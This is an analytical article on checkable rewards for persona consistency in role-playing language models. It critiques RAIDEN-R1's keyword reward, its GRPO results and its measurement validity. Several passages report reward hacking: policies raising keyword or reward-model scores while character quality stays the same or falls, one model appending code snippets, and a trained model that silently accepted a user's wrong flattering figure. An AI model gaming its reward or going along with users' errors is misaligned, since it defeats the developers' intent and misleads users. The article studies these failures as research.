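# Checkable rewards for persona consistency: keyword checks, checklists and rubrics, and where they stop measuring the property

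## Verifiable rewards, and why persona consistency resists them

Persona consistency is the degree to which a language model's replies fit its assigned character in facts, memory, limits of knowledge, voice and motives. It matters wherever people talk to a character instead of a general assistant, as in games, interactive fiction, tutoring and companion apps. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites a May 2025 industry report that one such service, Character.AI, had more than 25 million monthly users and 18 million characters. The survey also describes the usual failure, in which the character's personality drifts over a long conversation and sometimes collapses.

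Developers would like to train this failure away, and an obvious method to try is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has worked very well in mathematics and programming. A verifiable reward is a training score that a fixed rule or program computes, such as 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one. No program can tell whether a reply is in character, so designers score something close to it that a program, or a second language model with a list of criteria, can check.

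### How the training works

Reinforcement learning starts from a model, called the policy, that already writes passable replies. The policy samples several replies to a prompt, and a scoring function gives each reply a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats thousands of times with new prompts. Training doesn't require examples of ideal replies, so the score carries nearly all the information about what the designer wants.

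In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older form of this training, the score comes from a reward model, a second neural network that has learned from many pairs of replies which one people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open language model of the same name, replaced the reward model with a checking function, kept the rest of the setup, and coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". For a school mathematics problem, the function extracted the final number from the reply and compared it with the answer key. A match earned a fixed reward, and anything else earned zero.

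Most of the experiments that bear on persona rewards use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each reply with the other replies to the same prompt. The result is the reply's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward of reply i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the reply more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four answers are right in a group of 16, the number DeepSeek sampled per question in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, it gets +3.87. A rare success therefore gets a large advantage, even when the checker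 has accepted a wrong answer by mistake. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers* that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

When all 16 replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that such a group contributes nothing to training, however many of its replies were wrong. A persona check that nearly every reply passes is therefore of little use for training, even if its verdicts are accurate.

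The usual recipe also includes a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's objective more the further its probabilities move from those of the starting model. When the Tülu team weakened this penalty, their models drifted further and the average score across all their tests usually fell.

### One right answer, or many

Mathematics suits this scheme because a problem can be solved in many ways but still have only one final answer. DeepSeek required the model to put that answer in a marked box so that a rule could find it and compare it with the correct one. With this reward and another for correct formatting, accuracy on a 2024 American competition exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

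Suppose the task is to play a retired ship's cook who grew up in Lisbon, lost a brother at sea and dislikes talking about it. A user asks whether he misses the sea. He might grunt and change the subject, make a joke, or briefly admit that he does. All of these are in character, and an answer key that listed them would still reject other good replies. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a role-playing model on keyword rewards in *RAIDEN-R1* and describe the same problem, that any reply that fits the profile and the context could count as appropriate.

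*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) raises partial success as a separate difficulty for open-ended tasks in general. A single pass-or-fail verdict gives zero both to a cook who names the wrong home town in a perfect sailor's voice and to one who names the right town in the tone of a customer-service assistant, though they fail in different ways.

### The parts of persona consistency

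Two recent evaluation schemes for role-play, *EvolvingWorld* (2026) and *AdaMARP* (2026), start from nearly the same question, whether a reader would still recognise the character if the name were hidden. That question describes the whole property well, but answering it requires a reader. Both schemes then divide it into smaller questions. Together with other recent work, they suggest that the property has six parts, which vary considerably in how definitely they can be judged.

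| Part | What it asks of the ship's cook | Is there a definite answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Profile facts | He names Lisbon when a user asks where he grew up | Yes, where the profile states the fact |
| Memory of the conversation | He remembers the name the user gave twenty turns ago | Yes, where the conversation contains it |
| Limits of knowledge | He cannot report what the officers said behind a closed door | Yes, once someone has settled what he could know |
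| Voice | He is gruff with strangers and easier with old shipmates | Only for a few markers, such as a catchphrase |
| Motives and values | He refuses good money to sail with the captain he blames | Rarely |
| Justified change | He speaks of his brother after a long friendship, and not before | Rarely; it depends on a reading of the story |

Even the first two rows apply only when the conversation calls for the fact. A cook who mentions Lisbon in every reply is no more consistent than one who mentions it when asked, and the repetition is tiresome.

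A character can break persona by saying something true that the character could not know. In an example from *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Inspector Lestrade should not confirm a correct deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street, because Lestrade was not there to hear it. The paper's test has 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight novels. Each question offers four candidate answers and an option to decline, and declining is the only correct choice for 1,944 of them. A standard system that looks up relevant passages from the whole book answered 63.8% of the questions the character could answer, but declined only 10.0% of those it should have declined. A check for factual truth alone would probably have passed many of those failures.

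Researchers can write an answer key for what each character could know, but it takes a lot of work. Tang and colleagues had a language model record which characters could know each fact, then checked the records against the source scenes. The multiple-choice format also helps, because it offers the character a fifth option that an ordinary conversation does not.

A program can check only part of a character's voice. It could search for some of the style criteria in *EvolvingWorld*, such as catchphrases, sentence patterns and dialect, but the criteria also include emotional tone and naturalness, which are harder to check. A character's manner also varies. Tang and colleagues point out that Holmes is an excited experimenter when he first greets Watson, and moments later calmly deduces that Watson has been in Afghanistan. A profile that fixes one manner leaves out the other, and a reward that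 required the same markers in every reply would have the same problem.

The scoring guide in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) uses five grades to assess whether a character's actions fit their motives. The lowest grade goes to a character whose major actions conflict with earlier motives or follow no understandable logic, and the highest to one whose every major action "follows naturally" from motives, circumstances and relationship history. The guide also marks down emotions that reverse without events to justify them. It is hard to see how a string match could judge whether actions fit motives or whether events justify a change in emotion.

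Justified change most clearly separates consistency from sameness. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArcANE*, put the same question to a character at different points in a novel and expect different answers. In one case, a former bully returns after ten years to ask Harry Potter for help, and the early Harry should refuse, the middle one hesitate and the late one accept. A language model judge scores each reply from 1 to 100 against a reference written for that stage of the story. For the test novels, Song and colleagues kept a proposed line of character development only if at least two of three human annotators found it valid, and 205 of 223 passed. They still acknowledge that theirs is one defensible account of a character among several. A reference answer for this part of a persona is therefore an interpretation, and a good reply can disagree with it.

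### Proxy and target, and two ways to be wrong

A reward can be perfectly verifiable and still leave a wide gap between the proxy, which is the score that training raises, and the target, which is the property the designer wanted. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of many training runs, rates this gap as low for mathematics answers, medium for search questions scored by word overlap, and high for rewards on search habits or on the separate steps of filling in a web form, although a program computes all of these scores. Verma does not rate role-play, but a keyword reward for a persona seems closest to the high-gap cases, since it also checks one visible part of a larger performance.

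Song and colleagues found a mild form of this gap when they continued training a role-playing model with GRPO, using a reward for how well a reply fitted a single stage of the story. The rewarded scores rose by about nine points according to each of three judges. A separate score, for whether the character's replies developed properly from stage to stage, showed no reliable gain. It rose by 5.7 points with one judge and fell by 5.0 and 5.8 with the other two.

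A check can pass a single reply that lacks the property (a false positive) or fail one that has it (a false negative). Suppose a user asks the cook where he grew up and the program looks for the word "Lisbon". The reply "Not Lisbon, whatever they told you" passes, although it contradicts the profile. The reply "In the Alfama, up the hill from the Tagus docks" fails, although it is correct and better than the bare name.

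If the errors are random, a good reply earns an average reward of 1 − q and a bad one earns p, where p is the share of bad replies that pass and q is the share of good replies that fail. The difference that training has to work with therefore shrinks from 1 to 1 − p − q. This happens even in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of such errors, report a comparison on a standard set of problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, leaving a difference of about 0.90. A language-model judge in the same comparison rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, leaving about 0.50. Many of the rule-based errors have trivial causes. For example, a program that compares strings may not treat "1/2" and "0.5" as the same number.

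The calculation no longer holds when errors depend on something in the reply, such as its format or the presence of a word, because a policy can learn to produce those features, whereas it cannot learn to cause random errors. A keyword check makes errors of this kind, so it allows reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy score while the target property stays the same or gets worse.

### Why designers want a check anyway

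Checkable rewards make it practical to grade replies at the scale training requires. The first DeepSeek-R1 model trained for 10,400 steps on 512 replies each, more than five million replies in total, and no panel of readers could grade that many. In their survey of role-playing agents, Wang and colleagues add that human scoring is subjective and hard to repeat, whereas a program gives the same reply the same score every time. Verma values this because a developer who knows how the reward is computed can work out what it is pushing the model towards, and so has a chance of diagnosing a run that goes wrong.

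A learned reward model would solve the cost problem, but designers have reasons to distrust it. According to Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, models that learn from human preferences tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's researchers say they avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them is expensive. They used such models for general conversation, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

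*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) reports that several off-the-shelf reward models judged role-play no better than chance, and some did worse. Specialised models can do much better. Wang and colleagues describe a role-play reward model that agreed with human judgements more closely than GPT-4 did, but they note that such models often need separate training for each type of character or goal.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, accepts that checkable rewards are often less noisy, but makes a reasonable case that they capture a narrow notion of quality and that subjective tasks still need human feedback. By that reasoning, role-play mostly needs human feedback. Designers who use checkable persona rewards are betting that a narrow score with visible errors will train a better character than a broad score whose errors are hard to see.

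Researchers have tried to make persona consistency checkable in three main ways. The simplest uses a program to look for role-specific keys, which are words or phrases from the profile or the conversation that a correct reply should contain. Another asks the model to write structured reasoning before it replies, with labels or hints that a program can compare with a reference. The third uses a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a judge that decides whether the reply meets each one. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an exact-match reward is a rubric with a single criterion, so rubrics can cover voice and motive within the same basic scheme. But a language model is then doing the scoring again, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that such scorers tend to reward fluent prose even where it departs from the character.

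## From a character profile to a keyword reward

In May 2025, Wang and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University described how they turned character profiles into a reward that a program can compute. They started with questions about characters, attached to each one a small test that a program could run on any reply, and used those tests to train a model called RAIDEN-R1. Their method shows what a keyword reward requires before training can start, and their results show what happened to the parts of the persona that the reward did not cover.

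### Choosing questions that have answers

Half of the training questions came from RAIDEN, a benchmark of role-play conversations. Each turn has a reference reply and a label for the ability it tests. The experiment involves six of these abilities. Script-based knowledge means facts from the character's profile, and conversation memory means things mentioned earlier in the dialogue. Script-contradictory knowledge covers messages that conflict with the profile, and role-cognition boundary covers the limits of what the character could know. Topic advancement is how well the character carries a conversation forward, and topic shift is how well the character changes its subject.

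Wang and colleagues took their 1,000 training questions from only two categories, script-based knowledge and conversation memory, because questions in those categories have definite answers. The other four categories tested abilities that the reward did not cover.

Another 1,000 questions came from a general role-play dataset that had no such labels. The team generated 8,000 questions from the dataset's profiles and dialogue histories and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open Alibaba model they were about to train. They kept mainly the questions it got wrong, and added a few easy ones to balance question types and conversation lengths.

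The filter makes sense because a group of replies that all earn the same reward gives GRPO no training signal. The team sampled seven replies per question. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all seven replies are right in about 70% of groups. If it answers correctly half the time, fewer than 2% of groups are all right or all wrong.

But selecting for mistakes also selects for faulty questions. Suppose the model really fails 10% of the 8,000 questions, and another 2% have a bad reference answer that makes a correct reply look wrong. The filter keeps both kinds, so about one in six of the surviving questions would be faulty. The paper doesn't explain how the team decided which answers were wrong, so the true share could be much smaller or larger.

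### One key per question

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 then extracted keywords from the reply to each question. The next step depended on how many ways the answer could be phrased. When one word was nearly unavoidable, the team used what they call single-term validation.

Their example is a character from Fuzhou, the capital of Fujian province in south-eastern China. The user remembers that the character's home town is in Fujian and asks which city it is. To earn a single key, this question has to meet four conditions:

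1. It must be a WH-question, one that asks who, what, where, which and so on. This rules out yes-or-no questions and questions that offer two alternatives. "Which city?" qualifies.
2. The key must be a noun that names a distinct entity. "Fuzhou" qualifies, and a word such as "homesick" would not.
3. There must be exactly one valid key. Here that is the name of the city, since the user has already supplied the province.
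4. Four other models must all use the key when they reply to the same conversation. The team used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, MiniMax-abab6-chat and Baichuan-NPC. If one of them had written "the provincial capital" instead, the question would have failed.

The paper gives no reason for the first condition, but one is easy to supply. If a user asks "Are you from Fuzhou?", a search for "Fuzhou" would reject a correct "yes" and accept a denial that repeats the city's name.

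The fourth condition is the only one that tests the key against actual replies, and it is a fairly weak test. If one good reply in five omits the key, four independent good replies will still all contain it 41% of the time. The test also checks only whether good replies tend to contain the key, not how often bad replies do, although Wang and colleagues treat a match as strong evidence that a reply is correct.

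These conditions narrow the training data considerably. Asking the ship's cook which captain he last sailed under would probably be allowed. "Do you miss the sea?" fails because it is a yes-or-no question. "Why did you leave?" is unlikely to have a single noun as its answer, and "Who were your shipmates?" has several. The conditions therefore exclude most of the questions that would reveal his personality.

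### Several acceptable keys

For answers with more than one reasonable wording, the team used a longer procedure called multi-term dynamic parsing. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, expands the original key into variants with the same meaning. A larger model, Qwen-72B, removes the irrelevant ones. QwQ-32B then writes a short Python function that uses the remaining variants to decide whether a reply is correct.

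In the Fuzhou example, the variants include "Fuzhou City" and two traditional nicknames, Rongcheng ("Banyan City") and Sanshan ("Three Mountains"). The function returns "true" if the reply contains any of the variants. A character who says he comes from the Banyan City would fail the single-key test but pass this one.

The nicknames matter more than the longer forms. A program that searches for "Fuzhou" already matches "Fuzhou City", in Chinese as in English, so adding the longer form changes nothing. A nickname catches correct replies that the bare name would miss. But "three mountains" could also appear in a story about a hiking trip, so adding nicknames can also let wrong replies pass.

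To decide whether a function was good enough, the team collected ten existing replies to the question and had QwQ-32B judge them. They then ran the function on the same replies and kept the question if the function agreed with QwQ-32B on more than 70% of them, or at least eight of the ten.

How strict this threshold is depends on the mix of good and bad replies among the ten. If five are good and five are bad, a function that gets two wrong reduces the gap between the average rewards of good and bad replies from 1 to 0.6. That gap is closer to the language-model judge's in Gupta and Joshi's mathematics comparison than to the rule-based checker's. If nine are good, a function that returns "true" for every reply agrees with the judge nine times and passes. The paper doesn't report the mix, or how many functions only just reached the threshold.

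The test of the function is also not independent, because QwQ-32B proposes the variants, writes the function and judges the replies that test it. If it wrongly associates a nickname with Fuzhou, it will probably put the nickname on the list and also accept it in a reply, so the function and the judge would make the same mistake and agree. The paper describes no human check of the keys or the functions.

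Wang and colleagues decided against using a language model to score replies during training because such a model brings subjective bias. Yet eight language models help prepare their supposedly objective check, counting the four that supply reference replies and the one that filters the questions, so the judgement still takes place, but before training. This has benefits. A developer can read the keyword list for Fuzhou and delete "Three Mountains" before training starts, and the policy cannot raise its score on a string search through fluent prose alone.

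### From a match to a reward

Each finished question carries a label for its procedure, together with either a key or a function. The accuracy reward then follows a very short rule:

- If the question has a single key, the score is 1 when the reply contains it.
- If the question has a function, the score is 1 when the function returns "true".
- In every other case the score is 0.

GRPO applies the advantage it computes from this score to every word of a reply. If "Fuzhou" is followed by irrelevant text in a rewarded reply, training makes the irrelevant text more likely as well.

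This probably helps to explain a problem in the experiments, where the keyword reward left the model free to add extraneous content, such as snippets of code. A reply that names the character's home town and then prints code is out of character, but it still names the town. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or how early in training it began.

The team responded by adding conditions to a second reward, for format. This reward already required the model to put its reasoning between two markers and the character's reply after them. The new conditions were that Chinese characters make up more than 70% of the text, which would catch most code, and a restriction on certain special tokens. A response had to meet all of these conditions to earn the format point.

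The new rules deal with the symptom the team had noticed, but a model that answered "Fuzhou" and then recited the rest of the profile in Chinese would still collect both rewards. A model playing a character who has good reason to speak a lot of English would lose the format point for staying in character.

Wang and colleagues also leave unclear whether the keyword search covers the model's reasoning or only its reply. They define the input to both rewards as the model's response, which for the format reward has to include the reasoning. If the keyword search covers the reasoning too, a model could earn the accuracy point by mentioning Fuzhou there and then naming another city in the reply.

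### What improved and what got worse

The team first tried Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its GRPO training was unstable, so they moved to the 14-billion-parameter version. They trained it for one pass through the roughly 2,000 questions, scoring seven replies to each, or about 14,000 in total.

For comparison, they trained a copy of the model on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate reference replies. Claude 3.5 then judged whether each model's answers to a separate set of RAIDEN questions were correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each measure.

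| Measure | Used in training? | Original model | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script-based knowledge | Yes | 86.59 | 77.17 | 88.04 |
| Conversation memory | Yes | 80.25 | 86.92 | 88.65 |
| Script-contradictory knowledge | No | 84.75 | 71.19 | 81.36 |
| Role-cognition boundary | No | 62.77 | 42.68 | 51.44 |
| Topic advancement | No | 37.31 | 7.46 | 35.82 |
| Topic shift | No | 86.84 | 15.79 | 84.21 |

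Conversation memory improved most clearly, with the share of wrong answers falling from about 20% to 11%. The score for profile knowledge rose by only 1.45 points. One likely reason is that memory questions made up most of the training data, as the team mention when discussing the supervised model.

Supervised training did almost as well on memory but badly damaged the other scores, with topic shift falling from 86.84% to 15.79%. Wang and colleagues blame the emphasis on memory and the age of the RAIDEN data, in which some reference replies are worse in style than the original model's own. Supervised training teaches the model to copy the whole reply, including its style, whereas a keyword reward checks only for the key, so the model can phrase the rest in its own way.

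This is the paper's best argument for a keyword reward. When the available examples are mediocre, a reward that checks only a small part of the reply can do less harm than training the model to imitate them. But the comparison somewhat favors GRPO, because supervised training on better replies might have done much less damage.

GRPO still lowered all four measures that it did not train. Wang and colleagues describe the model's performance on them as "comparable" to the original's. Whether that is fair depends partly on the size of the tests, which they do not report. They also report no repeated runs.

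Only certain numbers of questions could produce these percentages. They fit 67 questions for topic advancement and 38 for topic shift. If those sizes are right, each score fell by one question, and "comparable" is a reasonable word. The results for script-contradictory knowledge fit 118 questions, with four fewer correct answers after training.

By the same arithmetic, the scores for script-based knowledge are consistent with 276 questions, of which the original model answered 239 correctly and the trained model 243. Chance alone could easily produce a gain of four questions, so the experiment provides little evidence that the reward improved the model's knowledge of its profile.

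The role-cognition boundary score, however, fell by more than 11 points, a larger change than the gain in memory, so "comparable" is hard to defend for this measure. Its test size can't be determined from the percentages, so a single result could partly reflect chance. But a second GRPO run from a different starting point gave a very similar result.

For that run, they first gave the model 10,000 worked examples of reasoning in character. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, which was then shortened and recast as the character's inner monologue, and Claude 3.5 wrote the replies. To their surprise, this preparation lowered the model's scores on every measure except the two about topics.

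GRPO then raised knowledge from 71.74% to 82.97% and memory from 53.78% to 76.89%, although both remained below the scores of the original, untrained model. The four measures that training did not target all fell again. Role-cognition boundary fell by about 12 points, from 48.78% to 36.59%. Two drops of that size on the same measure make chance a much less convincing explanation. *CRPO* (2026), which proposes a modified GRPO for role-play, describes a loss of character fidelity as a frequent result of ordinary GRPO.

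The choice of questions may have caused the drop. A question could get a single key only if it had a nameable answer, and even the longer procedure started from keywords in a reply. A question to which the character should respond "How would I know?" was therefore unlikely to enter the training set, so the policy earned points for supplying answers and rarely for declining to answer. The supervised model, which learned from the same data without a keyword reward, lost 20 points on this measure. That fits this explanation, but the supervised model also got worse at nearly everything else.

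Wang and colleagues did not test this. Questions that the character should decline to answer could test it, but a keyword check is poorly suited to scoring the responses because a character can say it doesn't know in so many ways.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gain in memory came from the keywords. The format reward made the model reason before it replied, and the team credit that reasoning for a case in which the trained model recalled a detail from early in a conversation and the original model did not. They did not train a model on the format reward alone, though doing so would have helped separate the two effects.

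Another weakness is that Claude 3.5 both extracted the keys and graded the test. This matters less for a question about a home town than for one about whether a character moved the conversation forward well. The paper doesn't compare Claude's grades with those of human readers.

*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises several earlier rewards for role-play, including keyword matching, as "indirect, partial, and fragile". The paper proposes a rival method, but "partial" is fair, and Wang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their rewards cover little beyond memory and consistency with the profile. A later method, *VeriRole* (2026), keeps the name of Wang and colleagues' reward but has the model extract hints from the context before it replies.

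The trained model also changed in ways that no key rewarded. Its reasoning was short, averaging 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it tended to think in the first person, as the character, while other models in the comparison would begin by noting that they had to read the character's background carefully. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model identified with its role, but they do not report how often it happened, and a model can write "I" in its reasoning without portraying the character any better.

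In one of their examples, a user congratulates a character on winning 385 Employee of the Month awards in a row, but the number in the profile is 374. The original model missed the discrepancy. The trained model identified it in its reasoning, but then accepted the praise without correcting the number. The team concede that this reply might score badly on the benchmark, but they consider it emotionally intelligent. That could be right for a modest character who dislikes contradicting people, but a character who is proud of every award would surely have corrected the user. A keyword check for "374" would fail the reply in both cases.

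## What a keyword match shows and what it misses

A keyword check that returns 1 shows only that a particular string occurs somewhere in the reply. The designer has to infer from this that the character answered the question correctly, and inferring that the model stayed in character takes many more assumptions. The designer can test both inferences on a fixed set of replies before training changes what the model writes. The home-town question from Wang and colleagues is a good one to try.

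Suppose the character is an ageing opera singer from Fuzhou who is vain, formal and sharp with strangers. As before, the user asks which city in Fujian she comes from, and the key is "Fuzhou".

### Wrong replies that pass

A keyword check for "Fuzhou" passes "I am not from Fuzhou", in Chinese as well as in English, just as the check for "Lisbon" passes the ship's cook's denial. It also passes "Xiamen, Quanzhou, Fuzhou, one of those", although the woman has evidently forgotten which one is her home town. "My sister settled in Fuzhou, but I'm from Quanzhou" passes too, although she names Fuzhou only as her sister's home.

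A programmer can add rules to catch some of these errors, but the rules also reject correct replies. Rejecting any reply that contains "not" would catch the denial, but it would also reject "Not Xiamen, you goose. Fuzhou." A rule against naming a second city would catch the list, along with "Fuzhou, though I trained in Xiamen." Mathematics checkers largely avoid this problem by reading only the marked answer box. An opera singer would break character if she put her home town in a box, so the program has to search everything she says.

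Accepting Fuzhou's nicknames as keywords adds other errors. The characters for Sanshan also begin "three mountains and five peaks", a common Chinese phrase for China's famous peaks, so the check passes a singer who says she was born in Xiamen and has toured the "three mountains and five peaks". Rongcheng, the other nickname, is also a district of Jieyang, a city in neighbouring Guangdong.

The reply "Fuzhou! Great question. Is there anything else I can help you with today?" passes a keyword check for "Fuzhou". That result is correct if the check is meant to measure knowledge of the profile. If it is meant to measure persona consistency, the result is a false positive that no improvement to the string search would fix.

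Denials and lists are probably rare in ordinary replies, since the model can answer from the profile it is given. But a match is also less reliable on harder questions. Suppose a key appears in 90% of correct replies and 10% of wrong ones. On an easy question, where 80% of replies are correct, 97% of the matching replies are correct. On a hard question, where only 20% of replies are correct, 69% of the matching replies are. Half of Wang and colleagues' training questions were mostly ones the model had got wrong, so a key that looks reliable on typical questions could do noticeably worse on theirs.

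### Right replies that fail

The singer might answer "On the Min, under the banyans", which anyone from Fujian would understand and which suits her better than the bare name. A search for "Fuzhou" or the nicknames would miss it.

The example function Wang and colleagues print has a more basic gap. It checks for four strings ("Fuzhou City", "Fuzhou, Fujian Province" and the two nicknames) but not for 福州, the plain two-character name. "My home town is Fuzhou", written in Chinese, contains none of the four, so the function as printed would return "false" for the most natural correct answer.

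The function is an illustration, and the team may well have included the plain name in the versions they ran. If they didn't, their ten-reply validation would probably have caught the omission, since three plain answers of "Fuzhou" would be enough to make the function fail. But the validation would then have discarded the question rather than repaired the list.

Rule-based checks in mathematics also usually fail by missing paraphrases. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three popular checkers on answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but on average the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct answers. They recognised fewer than 60% on general science questions, where answers vary more. The share of correct answers recognised also fell as the models got stronger, because stronger models solve problems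 whose answers are harder to match.

A miss is therefore much weaker evidence than a match. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct.

The singer could also decline to answer: "A lady does not tell strangers where she was born." No list of synonyms for Fuzhou will match this reply, because it doesn't contain the answer in any form. The reply would be odd from a woman who loves talking about herself, but it might be the best one available to a woman who left Fuzhou after a scandal. A keyword check scores the two cases the same, giving both zero if it searches for the city and full marks if it searches for phrases of refusal.

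### 374 awards or 385

The Employee of the Month case raises the same difficulty with a real reply. In its reasoning, the trained model identified that the user's figure of 385 awards should be 374, but its reply let the figure stand. Wang and colleagues introduce this as an example of a model rejecting a false premise while staying in character, then explain that the model avoided correcting the user. These descriptions don't fit together well, since the rejection took place only in the reasoning, which the other person in the scene would not hear.

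The reply fails to show knowledge of the profile, because a user could not tell it from the reply of a model that never noticed the error. The character has also accepted a false number, which may cause problems ten turns later.

The reply is harder to judge as role-play, because people often let flattering mistakes pass. But it could have corrected the mistake and still shown the emotional intelligence that the team saw in it. "Three hundred and seventy-four, but who's counting?" would have been friendly, correct and modest.

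The reasoning shows that the model registered the right number, but not that it kept quiet about it because of the character's personality. Two further trials would help settle this. One is to ask on the next turn exactly how many awards the character has won. An answer of 374 would suggest the model had knowingly let the error pass, and 385 would suggest the user's number had replaced the correct one. The other is to give the same compliment to a character whose profile describes a pedant. If the pedant also lets the error pass, the silence probably comes from a general habit of agreeing with users. Wang and colleagues report neither trial, and without them "failure" seems the better description.

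A search for "374" would also accept the wrong answer "374? No, I'm sure it was 385." Rejecting any answer that contains "385" would catch that one, but it would also reject the correct answer "Not 385, dear. 374."

### One group of seven

The seven replies below are invented, matching the number that Wang and colleagues sampled per question. The last column shows the GRPO advantage each reply would receive if the reward were a search for "Fuzhou".

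| The singer's reply | Contains the key? | A good reply? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fuzhou, naturally. Where else does one learn to sing?" | Yes | Yes | +0.87 |
| "Fuzhou! Is there anything else I can help you with today?" | Yes | No, wrong voice | +0.87 |
| "Not Fuzhou, whatever the programme notes claim." | Yes | No, contradicts the profile | +0.87 |
| "Xiamen, Quanzhou, Fuzhou, one of those." | Yes | No, she doesn't know | +0.87 |
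| "On the Min, under the banyans." | No | Yes | −1.15 |
| "A lady does not tell strangers where she was born." | No | Yes, if she is hiding her past | −1.15 |
| "Xiamen." | No | No, wrong city | −1.15 |

Four of the seven replies contain the key, so the mean reward is 4/7, or 0.57. The standard deviation is √(4/7 × 3/7), or 0.49. Each match therefore gets (1 − 0.57)/0.49, which is about +0.87, and each miss gets (0 − 0.57)/0.49, or about −1.15. (These figures use the population standard deviation. Some software uses the sample version, which gives +0.80 and −1.07.)

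If the singer is hiding her past, a perfect judge of her character would have given five of the seven replies the opposite sign. This group is unrepresentative because it includes every kind of error, and a real group would contain many more plain, correct answers.

The result for voice, however, does not depend on the mix. Whenever the singer's haughty answer and the customer-service answer appear in the same group, they receive the same advantage, so the keyword reward doesn't favour either one. The format reward doesn't help if all seven replies earn it, and the keyword reward contributes nothing if all seven name Fuzhou, even if six of them sound like customer service.

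### How much ten replies can establish

Ten replies are too few to show how reliable a multi-term function is. A function that agrees with QwQ-32B on eight of them, the lowest passing score, could plausibly have a long-run agreement rate anywhere from about 49% to 94% (the 95% Wilson interval). Even a function with a true agreement rate of 60% would pass about one time in six. With 80 agreements out of 100 replies, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

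The sample is even less informative about false positives, because only the wrong replies among the ten can produce them. If three are wrong and the function rejects all three, the same method still allows a false-positive rate of up to 56%. If models seldom write denials or lists of cities unprompted, the three wrong replies are also unlikely to include one.

Small samples without error margins are common in this field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In a training set of functions, unlike in a benchmark, mistakes in individual functions may partly average out over a thousand questions. But they won't if most functions make the same kind of mistake, and all of them search for strings without regard to negation.

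### Which questions survive

The filters on single-key questions probably prevent many of these errors, but they do so by selecting questions that suit the check. A question is kept only if four other models all use the key, which tends to remove questions where the character's personality affects whether the key appears. If the singer would naturally dodge, tease or answer in riddles, one of the four models may well play her that way, and the question is dropped. The remaining questions are ones that almost any cooperative speaker who had the profile would answer with the same word.

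The reward therefore doesn't measure voice or motive, because the check gives no credit for them and the questions offer few chances to show them. The multi-term procedure doesn't change this, because it adds only phrases with the same meaning, and good answers to a question about motive can mean different things.

Selection also makes the check look better than it is. The keys' measured accuracy on the surviving questions would probably be high, because those are the questions on which keys work. Bean and colleagues describe a similar problem in mathematics. The AIME, an American competition exam, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

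### What the score is supposed to mean

Psychologists faced this problem earlier, when they tried to measure things they could not observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that people are presumed to have and that shows in their test performance. Construct validity concerns how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that attribute.

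"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough evidence for someone who only wants to predict sweating. It is not enough to show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure something else, such as academic ambition. If it does measure ambition, the correlation should change when a financial threat causes the sweating, and someone has to check whether it does.

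Stronger claims about a keyword score need more evidence. A match is enough to show that the reply contains the word "Fuzhou". Showing that the model knows where the character comes from also takes evidence about denials, lists and paraphrases. The claim that the model is aware of its role needs much more, and the name Wang and colleagues chose, Verifiable Role-Awareness Reward, implies roughly that claim. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, the same keyword score can be valid as a measure of profile knowledge and invalid as a measure of persona consistency.

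Messick identifies two main ways a score can lose its meaning. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of the attribute. The home-town key, which checks one fact about the singer, is an extreme case. Checking a hundred facts would measure the model's recall more thoroughly, but it still wouldn't measure how the model portrays her. By contrast, *TRACE BENCH* (2026), a role-play benchmark from the Chinese company Kuaishou, breaks 200 roles into 5,498 requirements, about 27 per role, which cover personality, speaking style, limits of knowledge and more.

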